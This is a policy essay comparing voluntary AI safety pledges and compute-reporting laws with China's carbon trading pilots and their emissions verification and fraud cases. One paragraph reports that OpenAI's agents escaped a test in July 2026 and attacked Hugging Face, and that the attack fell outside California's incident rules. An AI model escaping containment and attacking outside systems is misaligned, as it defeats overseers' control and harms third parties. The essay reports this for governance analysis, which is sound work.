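An invented example illustrates the likeness to voluntary carbon trading. Suppose there are five developers, and a six-week delay costs the developer that makes it $100 million. Each delay also makes a disaster less likely, which is worth $30 million to each of the five. One developer's delay is worth $150 million to the group but only $30 million to the developer that pays for it, so a developer that cares only about profit will not delay. If a law made all five delay, each would pay $100 million and gain $150 million.

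A Chinese firm that bought a carbon credit was in the same position as an AI developer that delays alone. The firm paid the full price but shared the benefit with everyone else, including competitors that had no obligation to do the same.

In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,386 AI company employees similarly wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down by itself. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing everyone down. Amodei rejects a complete halt, partly because he fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, but he also wants legislation to control the pace.

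In one respect, acting alone achieves less in AI than in climate policy. If one firm avoids emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide, that tonne does no damage, whatever other firms emit. But if one developer delays a dangerous model and a competitor releases an equally dangerous one in the meantime, the public may be no safer. A developer's work on its own security, however, makes its model harder to steal whatever its competitors do. This work also protects the developer's property, so companies probably need less encouragement to do it.

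### Why companies sign anyway

The voluntary exchanges failed for lack of buyers, but a company can sign a safety pledge without anyone buying anything. The cost comes later, if the company keeps its word. Poor sales therefore made the exchanges' weakness obvious, whereas sixteen signatures look like success until somebody checks what the companies did. The closest Chinese parallel is the Tianjin exchange's plan for twenty firms to sign binding agreements on their emissions, which was stricter than the AI pledges because the firms would have been under contract.

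The small number of frontier developers also makes a difference. China's national carbon market covers thousands of emitters, but only six companies signed the 2026 accord, and they agreed to meet regularly to set standards. In the study of the 2023 commitments, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that publishes guidance on safety practices, complied better, averaging 74% compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The forum may have helped, or its members may have been more careful to begin with.

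Companies that watch one another can also lower their standards. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure their models' risk relative to competitors' models. If one company releases a more dangerous model, the others may have an excuse to do the same.

Companies may gain more from a safety pledge than Chinese firms gained from a carbon credit. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top" in which safer practices attract staff, and sometimes customers and good press, so competitors copy them. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few people. Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, but the Chinese exchanges mostly lacked the pressure he describes. Tianping could perhaps have advertised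 its offset to customers, but there is no sign that other insurers felt they had to match it.

Investors may not punish restraint either. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on news of Amodei's November plan. One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially as the shares had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before and now stood near $99.

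Legal protection is a more dependable benefit. In the European Union, a developer can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires a safety framework. A company can also hope to influence future rules by showing what is practical, and Amodei presents Anthropic's voluntary steps as a first version of the law he wants. Both benefits depend on an existing or expected law. If legislation began to look unlikely, companies might lose interest in their pledges, as members of the Chicago Climate Exchange seem to have done in 2010.

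### Preparing for law or delaying it

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and Korinek, 2024) calls self-regulation a useful first step but very unlikely to give enough protection as competition grows. It proposes that companies adopt safety standards early and governments make them binding later. The European Union and California have already done this to some extent by writing company frameworks into law. Voluntary practice also shows regulators what is feasible. For example, when one company hires an outside auditor, others find it harder to argue that it can't be done.

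AI companies' voluntary work may be more useful to regulators than the Chinese exchanges were, if it produces tests and audits that a regulator can adopt. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the same access as an employee, and Amodei wants the law to require them at every frontier company.

The argument that pledges delay legislation rests mainly on the 2026 accord. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, writes that the accord made self-regulation Washington's official response to an alarming series of safety failures. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called the accord only "a start". The accord leaves room for later legislation, but a government that doesn't want to regulate can cite it as a reason not to.

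Some in the industry have also spent heavily to prevent regulation. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes a political fund that started with more than $100 million, some of it from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who also signed the accord. By October 2026 the fund was struggling and had reported no new donations for a quarter, while groups that favour AI safety had become major donors.

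So far, there is little evidence that voluntary pledges prevent law. Biden issued his executive order three months after the first White House commitments, and European governments reached provisional agreement on the AI Act in December 2023. The voluntary commitments remained after Trump revoked the compulsory order. In China, Xie Zhenhua promised pilot carbon trading when the oldest exchanges were only a year old.

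AI governance is no longer entirely voluntary in America either. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the government directed Anthropic to restrict access to two models because of what they could do in cyberattacks, and later asked OpenAI to limit the first release of another. These interventions alone don't put AI governance ahead of Chinese carbon policy in 2009, when Chinese firms also faced compulsory energy and pollution rules.

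The bigger difference is what the two governments wanted. By the end of 2009, Beijing had set an emissions target that it needed firms to help meet. Washington has set no comparable target for AI, and on the day of the accord Trump vowed not to "stifle" the technology.

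## How the pilots measured and checked emissions

The seven pilot governments set up yearly monitoring, reporting and verification (MRV), in which each firm calculated its own emissions and an outside company, the verifier, checked the result. In Beijing, MRV was good at correcting honest mistakes. Some power stations in the later national market, which used the same process, submitted forged coal tests, and their verifiers accepted them.

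### The annual cycle

The cycle usually begins with a monitoring plan, in which the firm lists its emission sources, the meters and records it will use, and the staff responsible. Tianjin, Shanghai, Guangdong and Hubei required a plan, but Beijing and Chongqing did not, according to *A Survey of the MRV Systems for China's ETS Pilots* (2014), a Partnership for Market Readiness report by the Beijing consultancy SinoCarbon.

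The firm then collected a year of data. Most pilots counted emissions for a whole company, whereas the European market counts them for each installation. Chinese companies already kept energy statistics at company level, and many had trouble saying how much fuel a particular plant used. But it wasn't always clear what to count as part of a company. For example, a factory might have staff housing on its site, and a shopping mall might have tenants large enough to report for themselves.

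Firms mostly calculate their emissions from the fuel they use. Five pilots also let them measure the gas in the chimney, but this costs more and isn't always more accurate, because turbulence can throw off the readings.

The firm sent its report to the local government, and a verifier reviewed the paperwork and visited the site. In Beijing, the verifier compared the report with fuel invoices and energy bills, checked whether the meters worked, and gave the firm a list of errors to correct. Of 1,605 visits, 1,392 lasted a single day. A second team at the verifier reviewed the work before it went to the city, whose officials could ask further questions before certifying the final figure.

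Beijing added another check on emissions in 2015. Three independent experts graded each verification report, and the city paid for a different verifier to visit about a third of the firms again.

Even a small error in the certified figure can be worth a lot of allowances. The Xuchang Ecology and Environment Bureau's *禹州市6月份 某电厂涉温室气体排放案* describes a power station in Henan province with verified emissions of 524,958 tonnes in the national market for 2019 and 2020. It had received 417,659 free allowances, so it was 107,299 short. If the verifier's figure had been 1% lower, the station would have needed about 5,250 fewer allowances.

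### From tonnes of coal to tonnes of carbon dioxide

Suppose a factory burns 20,000 tonnes of coal in a year. The figures here are invented, but the method is the standard one.

- Each tonne of coal gives 20 gigajoules of heat, so the factory gets 400,000 gigajoules.
- The coal contains 0.026 tonnes of carbon per gigajoule, which makes 10,400 tonnes of carbon.
- About 98% of the carbon burns, or 10,192 tonnes. The rest stays in the ash.
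- A molecule of carbon dioxide weighs 44 units, of which carbon makes up 12. Multiplying 10,192 by 44/12 gives 37,371 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

If the factory also buys 5,000 megawatt-hours of electricity, at 0.58 tonnes of emissions per megawatt-hour, it adds 2,900 tonnes and reports 40,271 tonnes in total.

Small firms often struggled to measure how much coal they burned. The Partnership for Market Readiness found that some weighed their coal only when they paid for it, then estimated how much they had burned by counting cartloads. The coal's heat and carbon content were even harder to measure because both require laboratory tests, so the pilots let many firms use default values from the official guidelines.

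Using a default instead of a test can change the result a great deal. If the factory had no test and the default were 0.033 tonnes of carbon per gigajoule, its calculated emissions from the same coal would be 47,432 tonnes, 10,061 more than with the test.

### Why the pilots counted electricity

A firm in the pilots had to hold allowances for the electricity it bought as well as the fuel it burned. *Emissions trading in China* (Zhang, Karplus and colleagues, 2014) gives two main reasons for including emissions from purchased electricity. First, up to 80% of some provinces' emissions come from making things elsewhere that people in the province use, and a pilot that ignored imported electricity would have missed many of these indirect emissions. Second, electricity is fairly easy to meter.

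The other reason was the state's control of electricity prices. In a free market, a power station that has to buy allowances raises its prices, which gives its customers a reason to save electricity. Chinese power stations could not raise their prices this way, so the pilots gave large customers a direct reason to save by making them hold allowances too. The drawback is that the same tonne of emissions can count twice, once at the power station and once at the factory.

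The national market has since dropped most of this. *Changes of China's National ETS* (Zhou, 2025) explains that purchased electricity accounts for less than 0.1% of the power industry's emissions, but counting it adds a lot of work for companies, verifiers and regulators. Steel, cement and aluminium producers also answer only for their direct emissions, according to Reccessary. This leaves out a large part of aluminium's emissions, because smelting uses enormous amounts of electricity.

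### Why existing statistics would not do

China had collected energy statistics for decades, but they were not accurate enough to determine what a firm owed. At one point, total emissions calculated from provincial figures differed from the national figure by about 20%, a gap the size of Japan's annual emissions. The government later raised its coal statistics for 1998 to 2014, by as much as 14% for a single year.

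Companies supplied the original numbers and local governments added them up, with little outside scrutiny. Both had reasons to make the numbers look good. Zhang and colleagues write that the government's energy targets had become part of the performance reviews of local officials and the heads of state companies.

Public statistics also lacked figures for individual facilities, processes and products. Qian, Hu and Jin (2018) argue in *Constructing China's MRV System* that a carbon market needs this detail.

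Someone therefore had to check each firm's figures. The Partnership for Market Readiness writes that emitters should normally pay for this, but that local governments paid for checks on past emissions to help start the schemes. Beijing and Guangdong also assigned verifiers to firms, while Shenzhen let firms choose their own from the beginning.

A verifier paid by the city also had less reason to please the firm. This was especially useful at the start, when grandfathering gave many firms a reason to exaggerate their past emissions. Once trading began, they could gain by underreporting their emissions.

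### The Beijing and Hubei study

*Study evaluates China's progress in establishing accounting measures* (MIT News) summarises the most detailed evidence on the pilots' figures, a 2019 study led by Da Zhang of MIT with colleagues at Tsinghua and Wuhan universities. The researchers compared the emissions each firm first reported with its verifier's figure. If a firm reported 110 tonnes and the verifier found 100, the discrepancy was 10%.

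The study covered 403 of the 415 organisations that joined the Beijing pilot in 2013, including universities, hospitals, government offices and industrial firms. The average discrepancy there fell from 17% for emissions in 2012 to 4% for 2014 and 2015. In Hubei it fell from 6% in 2014 to 5% in 2015, a change small enough to be due to chance.

The Hubei result is weaker evidence. The researchers could get both sets of figures for only 63 of the pilot's 164 firms, because many of the others never submitted their own reports. Some overlooked the requirement or lacked the skills to meet it, and the province did not always enforce it. The 63 firms were probably better organised than the rest, which may explain why Hubei's discrepancies started so low.

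Averages also hide how uneven the mistakes were. For each source of emissions, at least half of the firms' figures matched the verifier's. A few were far off, including some up to 1,000 times too high, mainly because of unit conversion errors. The researchers compressed these extreme values in their statistical tests so that they would not dominate the results.

To find out why the figures differed, the researchers read 1,612 confidential verification reports from Beijing. The average firm made 3.7 errors in its report for 2012 and 1.9 in its report for 2015. Errors from misunderstanding the rules fell from 1.6 to 0.7 per firm, and errors from inattention fell from 1.2 to 0.7. Firms misread meters, left out equipment or counted emissions that the rules didn't cover. Firms that made more of these errors also had larger discrepancies, so firms do seem to have learned how to report.

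Gas and electricity figures were also far off at first, even though both are metered. Someone still has to know which meters to include, read them correctly and record the results. The Partnership for Market Readiness adds that firms sometimes forgot to have their meters recalibrated. However, metered use also produces a bill that a verifier can compare with the firm's report.

### What happened when firms paid their verifiers

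In 2016 Beijing stopped paying for most verification, partly to free up money for checking firms that were new to the scheme. Firms had to pay for verification of their 2015 emissions and could choose the verifier. A verifier that annoyed a client risked losing that client's business, so the researchers looked for signs that firms were choosing lenient verifiers.

They first estimated how strict each verifier was. A strict verifier tends to change a firm's emissions figure in the direction that costs the firm money. That meant lowering the figure for 2012, which helped to set free allowances, and raising it for later years, when the firm had to hand in allowances. Moving from the busiest verifier to one of the stricter ones shifted the result against a firm by about six percentage points on average, so firms could gain by choosing a more lenient verifier.

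There was little sign that firms sought out lenient verifiers. Fewer than a third changed verifier for 2015, and those with bad results the year before were no more likely to change than others. Firms that switched did not move to more lenient verifiers, or to ones whose reports the city's experts had graded poorly. Discrepancies did not change noticeably when a firm switched, or when it kept the same verifier for several years. Most of the improvement in Beijing came before firms began paying their verifiers, and the second visits found no manipulation.

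The statistical tests have a serious limitation because they all depend on the gap between the firm's figure and the verifier's. There is no gap if the firm forges a document and the verifier believes it, or if the two agree on a false number beforehand. The researchers also judged each verifier against the others, so they would have missed it if all the verifiers became more lenient together.

They also had only one year of figures from after the change. They acknowledge that they can't prove firms simply got better at reporting, and that nobody had properly tested whether the pilots could detect deliberate fraud. They advise that governments or international bodies pay verifiers in the early years, and that governments commission second checks once firms start paying. Beijing went a little further in 2017 by making firms change verifier every three years.

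### Forged coal tests in the national market

Qian and colleagues, who all worked at SinoCarbon, warned in 2018 that verification was not ready for a national market. More than 7,000 businesses would need checking, mostly between March and May, and there were too few experienced verifiers. Some verifiers were bidding for work below cost. Nobody evaluated their performance properly, and the penalties for bad work were too weak.

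The first big case came to light in July 2021, the month the national market opened. A power station in Inner Mongolia had altered the dates on tests of its coal's carbon content. Dialogue Earth's *Better data is key to success of China's carbon market* estimates that this affected allowances for at least a million tonnes, worth $7 million. China Policy's *cracking down on carbon cowboys* gives two million tonnes and 100 million yuan, roughly twice as much. The power station had to pay for the missing allowances but received no further penalty.

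The environment ministry, which had taken over carbon trading from the NDRC in 2018, then sent out 31 inspection teams. They examined firms' emissions reports between October and December 2021 (Hou, 2022, *Monitoring companies slammed for enabling false carbon emission reports*). On 14 March 2022 the ministry named four companies that had forged data or failed to check it.

The worst allegations concerned Zhongtan Nengtou, a Beijing consultancy. S&P Global (2022) reports the ministry's finding that the firm had forged coal tests and misreported how much coal its clients burned. It advised clients that had not kept their monthly coal samples from 2019 and 2020 to prepare fake ones. It also promised in its contracts to turn clients' losses on allowances into profits. Liaoning Dongmei, a testing laboratory, received samples in batches but issued a separate, falsely dated report for each month.

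The ministry criticized the other two companies, SinoCarbon and Qingdao Xinuo, for their work as verifiers. It said that the people who signed SinoCarbon's reports had not done the checking, and that the company had ignored obvious forgeries. It also said that Qingdao Xinuo's staff mostly walked around and took photographs, then claimed to have checked coal records that did not exist. Reuters' *China slams firms for falsifying carbon data* (2022) carries a correction clarifying that not every charge applied to every company.

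SinoCarbon replied that quarantine rules had disrupted its work and that firms had deceived it with false documents. Both may be true, but detecting false documents is part of a verifier's job. SinoCarbon was also one of the most experienced companies in the business. It had advised the government on the design of China's carbon markets, and its staff had described the weaknesses of verification four years earlier.

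### Why cheating paid

Some observers blame the faking of coal tests on the rule for default values. In December 2019 the authorities announced a very high default for the carbon content of coal, to encourage power stations to test what they burned. But the national market's first round covered emissions in 2019 and 2020, and by the time of the announcement power stations had burned nearly all their coal for 2019. Those that had kept no samples could no longer test it, so they had to accept the high default or fake a test.

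China Policy's figures for Inner Mongolia imply a price of about 50 yuan per allowance. At that price, the owner of the invented factory would save about 500,000 yuan by faking a test to avoid the higher default, while the fine for forging data was at most 30,000 yuan.

The late announcement can't be the whole explanation, because power stations had plenty of time to arrange honest tests for 2020. The checks were also poor. Dialogue Earth points out that provincial governments chose the verifiers, tended to prefer local ones and set aside little money to pay them. Forgeries got through in the national market even though the provinces paid verifiers with public money, as Beijing had done early on, so public funding does not guarantee honest figures.

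### Honest error in one case, fraud in the other

The study measured disagreement between firms and verifiers across almost a whole city, while the ministry's inspectors searched the underlying documents for wrongdoing. The ministry then publicised some of the worst cases. If a verifier had accepted a forged coal test, the study would have found no discrepancy. We also cannot estimate how common forgery was among more than 2,000 power stations from the four companies that were exposed.

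There were probably real differences in behaviour as well. The amounts at stake in the Beijing pilot were much smaller. Most of its firms emitted between 10,000 and a million tonnes a year, and more than half were not industrial, while the fraud in Inner Mongolia alone involved at least a million tonnes. The price of an allowance does not explain the differences, since Beijing's was about 52 yuan in April 2014, close to the price implied by the Inner Mongolia case.

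How easily a firm could misreport its emissions also depended on what evidence it would have to fake. A university's emissions come largely from gas and electricity, and its suppliers keep their own records of what it used. A power station collected the sample used to measure the carbon content of its coal, and nobody could repeat the test once the coal was burned. Beijing had coal-burning firms too, but they faced a real chance of a visit from a second verifier.

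Zhang Xiliang, a co-author of the study and the chief designer of the national market, made much the same point about inexperience to China Policy's readers in 2022. He thought many of the market's data problems were honest mistakes, as in Beijing, and that some firms were using legal loopholes in the coal rules. He had an interest in defending the market, but he is probably right that much of the bad data was not fraudulent. The forgeries are still serious, because false data from a few large power stations can distort the total more than careless errors from hundreds of offices.

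### The checks that followed

The Ministry of Ecology and Environment first responded by making coal tests harder to backdate. Its *《关于做好2022年企业温室气体排放报告管理相关重点工作的通知》解读* (2022) explains the new rules, which took effect that April. Power stations had to get a test report from an accredited laboratory within 40 days of the end of each month and upload it with their fuel records, so a consultant could no longer invent a year's tests just before the annual report.

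The laboratory also had to test the same sample for heat content, hydrogen, sulphur and moisture. These properties are related, so a false carbon figure is more likely to be inconsistent with the others. Power stations had to publish their verified emissions for 2019 and 2020, and local officials were to inspect the stations at random. Conflict-of-interest rules barred verifiers from trading allowances or advising the firms they checked. Verifiers still did not need a licence, but provinces had to assess their work and publish the results.

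The ministry also replaced the very high default. But in June 2022 it relaxed the testing rule to help firms during the pandemic. A firm with at least three months of tests could use the average of those tests for the months it had missed. Dialogue Earth notes that a firm could exploit this by testing only when it was burning lower-carbon coal.

Later guidelines set out in detail how to check coal consumption, carbon content and heat. In *China's measures to fix energy sector's emissions data will improve credibility*, Xue quotes an analyst who called the guidelines one of the most important developments in the market's rules. By November 2022 the ministry was proposing tighter emissions benchmarks for coal plants. S&P Global's *China tightens emissions benchmarks for coal plants in national carbon market* (2022) attributes this change to better carbon accounting.

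China is still working on its emissions data. Climate Cooperation China's *MEE publishes list of firms that supported data manipulation* notes that the national climate plan of July 2026 covers the data systems needed for climate policy. But the market has become harder to check because it now includes steel, cement and aluminium. Sxcoal's *China sets carbon allowance quotas for power, steel, cement, aluminium sectors* (2026) reports that the ministry set out allowances for these sectors in September 2026. A steelworks has many more processes and products than a power station, and Qian and colleagues found that China's early measurement guidelines worked badly in steel.

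## Compulsory reporting of AI compute

In the Chinese pilots, a firm's emissions figure determined how many allowances it owed. Most laws on frontier AI use compute only to decide which developers must follow the rules. As of December 2026, the European Union requires developers to report large training runs to a regulator. California applies its safety rules to developers above a certain amount of compute but does not make them report the amount.

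### Current laws in Europe and America

Under the EU's AI Act, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission tells providers to estimate the total before the main training run begins, so a notice can arrive months before the model is finished. The notice must include evidence that the model meets the threshold. Providers must also record how much compute they used and how long training took, and give these records to the Commission on request, but they don't have to publish them.

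Passing the threshold only creates a presumption of systemic risk. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold because of what it can do or how many people use it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer must publish a report on each new model above that line and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as trusting companies to manage their own risks while giving government the power to verify what they say. However, none of the required documents currently has to give the model's compute, so each developer works out for itself whether the law applies, and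 the state receives no figure to check.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect at the start of 2027. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American think tank AEI, groups them with SB 53 as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York has also opened a register of large developers. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028 and, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, is the first state to do so. Compute helps determine which developers each law covers, but neither law appears to require them to report their compute figures, though an Illinois auditor might well ask for them.

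President Biden's order of October 2023 came closer to Chinese-style reporting than any of these state laws. Developers planning a run of more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, security and safety test results. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second had to report its location and computing power. Running at 40% of its maximum speed, such a cluster would take 29 days to reach 10^26 operations, so officials could have compared the reported training runs with the reported machines. In September 2024 the department proposed making the reports quarterly. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

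### Bills that would require approval

Disclosure rules, such as SB 53's on safety frameworks, give information to the public, while notification rules, such as Europe's, give it to a regulator. Neither stops a developer from going ahead, as a permit system can.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three federal proposals, none of which was law in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest to a permit system, because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The other two are Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

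Approval before release comes late, since by then the developer has finished training the model and may be using it internally. To intervene earlier, a regulator would need to know about training runs in advance, and the European notices provide that information.

SB 27, a bill before California's legislature, would cap the share of its compute that a developer could use for frontier AI research and development. Senator Josh Becker introduced it on 7 December 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues explain in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026) that it would apply to developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on this research and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. They support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors. Mowshowitz also endorses it in *RTFB* (2026) but expects some very good objections to its main provisions.

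To enforce SB 27, a regulator would have to know what a company does with all its chips, which is a much bigger job than checking one training run. The cap also resembles a Chinese intensity limit, because a developer that bought more chips to serve customers could also do more research.

### How to calculate training compute

Suppose a developer trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens (word fragments). There are two standard ways to calculate the compute.

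The parameter method multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and by six. Running a token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For a model with 2×10^11 parameters trained on 1.5×10^13 tokens, the total is 1.8×10^25 FLOP. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, as many now do, the formula counts only those.

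The hardware method calculates the total from the chips used. If the developer used 10,000 chips for 52 days, they ran for about 4.5 million seconds. Each chip can do at most 10^15 operations a second, but these averaged 40% of that maximum because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. The total is 10,000 × 4.5 million × 10^15 × 0.4, which is again 1.8×10^25 operations.

The Commission's guidelines accept either method and allow an error of up to 30%. The true figure in the example would then be between about 1.3×10^25 and 2.3×10^25, which is above the European threshold.

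The hardware method has the same weakness as the calculation for coal, where the carbon content was harder to establish than the weight. Chips and days are easy to count, but the 40% utilization rate comes from the developer's own logs. If the developer claimed 20%, its reported compute would fall to 9×10^24 FLOP, just under the European threshold, while its cloud bill would stay the same.

Operations also differ in precision. Many chips can do about twice as many 8-bit operations a second as more precise 16-bit ones, but the legal thresholds count both equally. A developer that switched to 8-bit arithmetic could double its FLOP without using more chips or time.

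### Hard cases

Developers often train a model in stages, sometimes months apart or in different data centres. If the developer in the example split its run into two equal stages, each would use 9×10^24 FLOP, which is below the European threshold. The AI Act therefore counts the total across stages, and SB 53 counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and other changes along with the original run. But somebody has to connect the stages, because a cloud company that hosted only one would have no reason to think the model was above the threshold.

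Under the Commission's guidelines, a firm that modifies another firm's model, for example by fine-tuning it, becomes responsible for the result as a provider if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. For the model in the example, the threshold is 6×10^24 FLOP. Few firms would come near this, but a developer can remove a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of that compute, so the rule may miss the firm that made a model dangerous.

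Some of a model's training text may come from another model. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so a model with 500 billion parameters that produces a trillion tokens uses about 10^24 FLOP. This would add about 6% to the total in the example. SB 53's definition of training compute, unlike the AI Act's, does not mention such synthetic data.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, is harder to deal with. The small model can acquire much of the larger one's ability with far less compute. Counting the compute used to generate the larger model's text still leaves out the compute used to train that model. New York's legislature tried to close this gap in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

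In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts many problems and training reinforces whatever worked. The six-times formula fits this badly because the model may generate a huge number of attempts and learn from only some of them. If the 200-billion-parameter model generated 10 trillion tokens of attempts, it would use 4×10^24 FLOP before any learning. SB 53 explicitly counts RL, and a developer that reported only its pretraining would leave out a growing part of its compute.

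None of the thresholds counts inference, although a model that "reasons" for longer before answering can often solve harder problems. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) cited growing evidence that pretraining might be "hitting a wall" and warned that the new laws assumed progress would come from larger pretraining runs just as companies were turning to longer reasoning. OpenAI's pretraining has since improved faster than ever, but the gap in the laws remains. Inference can also be hard to distinguish from training. If a company later trains a model on work that its AI agents did for customers, the compute behind that work arguably went into generating training data.

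### Whether meters and bills are enough

Christoph's case for regulating compute relies partly on cloud companies already metering and billing for it. A bill helps because it comes from another company and is harder to forge than an internal log. But it usually counts chip-hours, without showing how heavily the chips were used or for what.

A developer that rents 100,000 of the chips in the example for a year and runs them at 40% of their maximum speed would use about 1.3×10^27 FLOP. That is enough for a dozen training runs of 10^26 FLOP, but the developer might have done only one and used the rest for failed experiments and answering customers. The bill therefore puts an upper limit on the size of the largest run but gives little other information about it. Google and xAI also run their own data centres, where no outside company sends a bill.

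Meters didn't prevent errors in Beijing either, where firms at first misread or overlooked their gas and electricity meters. AI developers probably keep better records, but they would face similar questions about which machines and weeks to include.

A disclosure by Anthropic shows how poorly outsiders can estimate training compute. On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said the company had used less than 10^26 FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he said that people outside the company had generally overestimated the figure. Developers usually keep these numbers secret from competitors, and McCandlish acknowledged that publishing them had a downside.

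One of the outsiders, Vladimir Nesov, estimates AI companies' training compute in posts on the forum LessWrong. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 models with about 3×10^26 8-bit operations, the equivalent of around 50,000 chips. After the disclosure, Nesov halved the chip estimate and concluded that Anthropic had probably used 16-bit arithmetic. Evidently, a careful analyst using public information can make an error large enough to put a model on the wrong side of a legal threshold.

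A frontier developer can't easily hide tens of thousands of chips or the electricity they use. It is much harder for regulators to establish how much compute went into a particular model, because they have to rely on the company's internal records.

### Who could verify the figures

A cloud company knows who rented its chips, how many they rented and for how long. It can also monitor electricity use and the traffic between machines, which may be enough to distinguish a large training run from ordinary inference. It normally can't see the customer's code or data, and it sees only its own part of a run spread across several providers. The companies best placed to check OpenAI and Anthropic would also profit from their success, since Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic.

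An auditor with access to the developer's systems can compare training logs with chip-hours and electricity bills, check the number of parameters and tokens, and ask what happened in weeks the developer left out. But many of these records come from the developer, as coal samples came from Chinese power stations. An auditor who reads only the final report could miss a forgery, as the Chinese verifiers did.

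California has begun to regulate AI auditing. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes two recently signed laws. One sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and the other creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. China did not require its verifiers to be licensed, even after the coal scandal. A group advising the governor also recommended in November that companies undergo independent testing throughout training and deployment. These checks concern safety, but the same auditors could also verify reported FLOP.

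Chips could also record what they do. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. An inspector could later ask the developer for the data and code behind the snapshot and repeat part of the training to see whether the result matched. Such a system could detect a run that the developer never reported. It would require a reliable register of where the chips are, protection against tampering, and changes to the chips that the millions already in use do not have.

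A regulator would do best to combine these methods. Cloud companies and electricity suppliers can show that a large run was possible, and an auditor can find out whether it happened.

### Why a fixed threshold drifts

Even an accurate compute figure would become a worse guide to danger over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If efficiency triples, a model that needed 3×10^26 FLOP needs only 10^26, and a law that applies above 10^26 no longer covers it. Carbon reporting does not have this problem, because the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide does not depend on the efficiency of the power station that emitted it.

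McCandlish attributes many of the recent gains in capability to better algorithms and expects AI to speed up research on them. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended that the threshold for large developers' models be 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's. It believes this would affect Anthropic more than most developers, because it thinks its own training is unusually efficient. The proposal at least runs against the company's interest in avoiding paperwork. But if efficiency keeps improving, a threshold of 10^25 will also become too high, and lowering it again would cover more and more models that nobody considers dangerous.

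The disclosure also worried people who want to use compute to enforce international agreements. In the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) feared that developers might soon be able to build dangerous models on clusters too small to monitor. Nesov replied that this depended on how much compute the dangerous capabilities required. Nesov guessed that new training methods in 2026 had made compute about three times as effective, but that matching one of Anthropic's strongest models would still take around 10^26 FLOP.

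A well-known gap in California's law is harder to attribute to compute thresholds. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports the state's view that the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. McCandlish blames reliance on the compute threshold. The law's definition of an incident may matter at least as much. A developer's loss of control over a model generally counts only if it causes death or injury, and lowering the compute threshold would not change that requirement.

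The EU's approach handles drift better because the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold. To do so, the Commission needs other evidence of what the model can do, and OpenAI suggested a possible form of such evidence in late 2026.

### The dispute over perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. If a model always gave the correct next token a probability of one half, its perplexity would be 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Researchers usually quote the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss. A perplexity of 2 is a loss of about 0.69.

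In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. Developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

OpenAI also published the losses of 13 of its models on some of its own code that it had kept out of their training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and that models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Pachocki expects another set of new abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has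 fallen by about 0.156 a year since then. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

A limit on perplexity has an advantage over a limit on compute because it would still apply to more efficient pretraining. If a developer gets the same result with a third of the FLOP, its compute use falls but its model's perplexity does not change.

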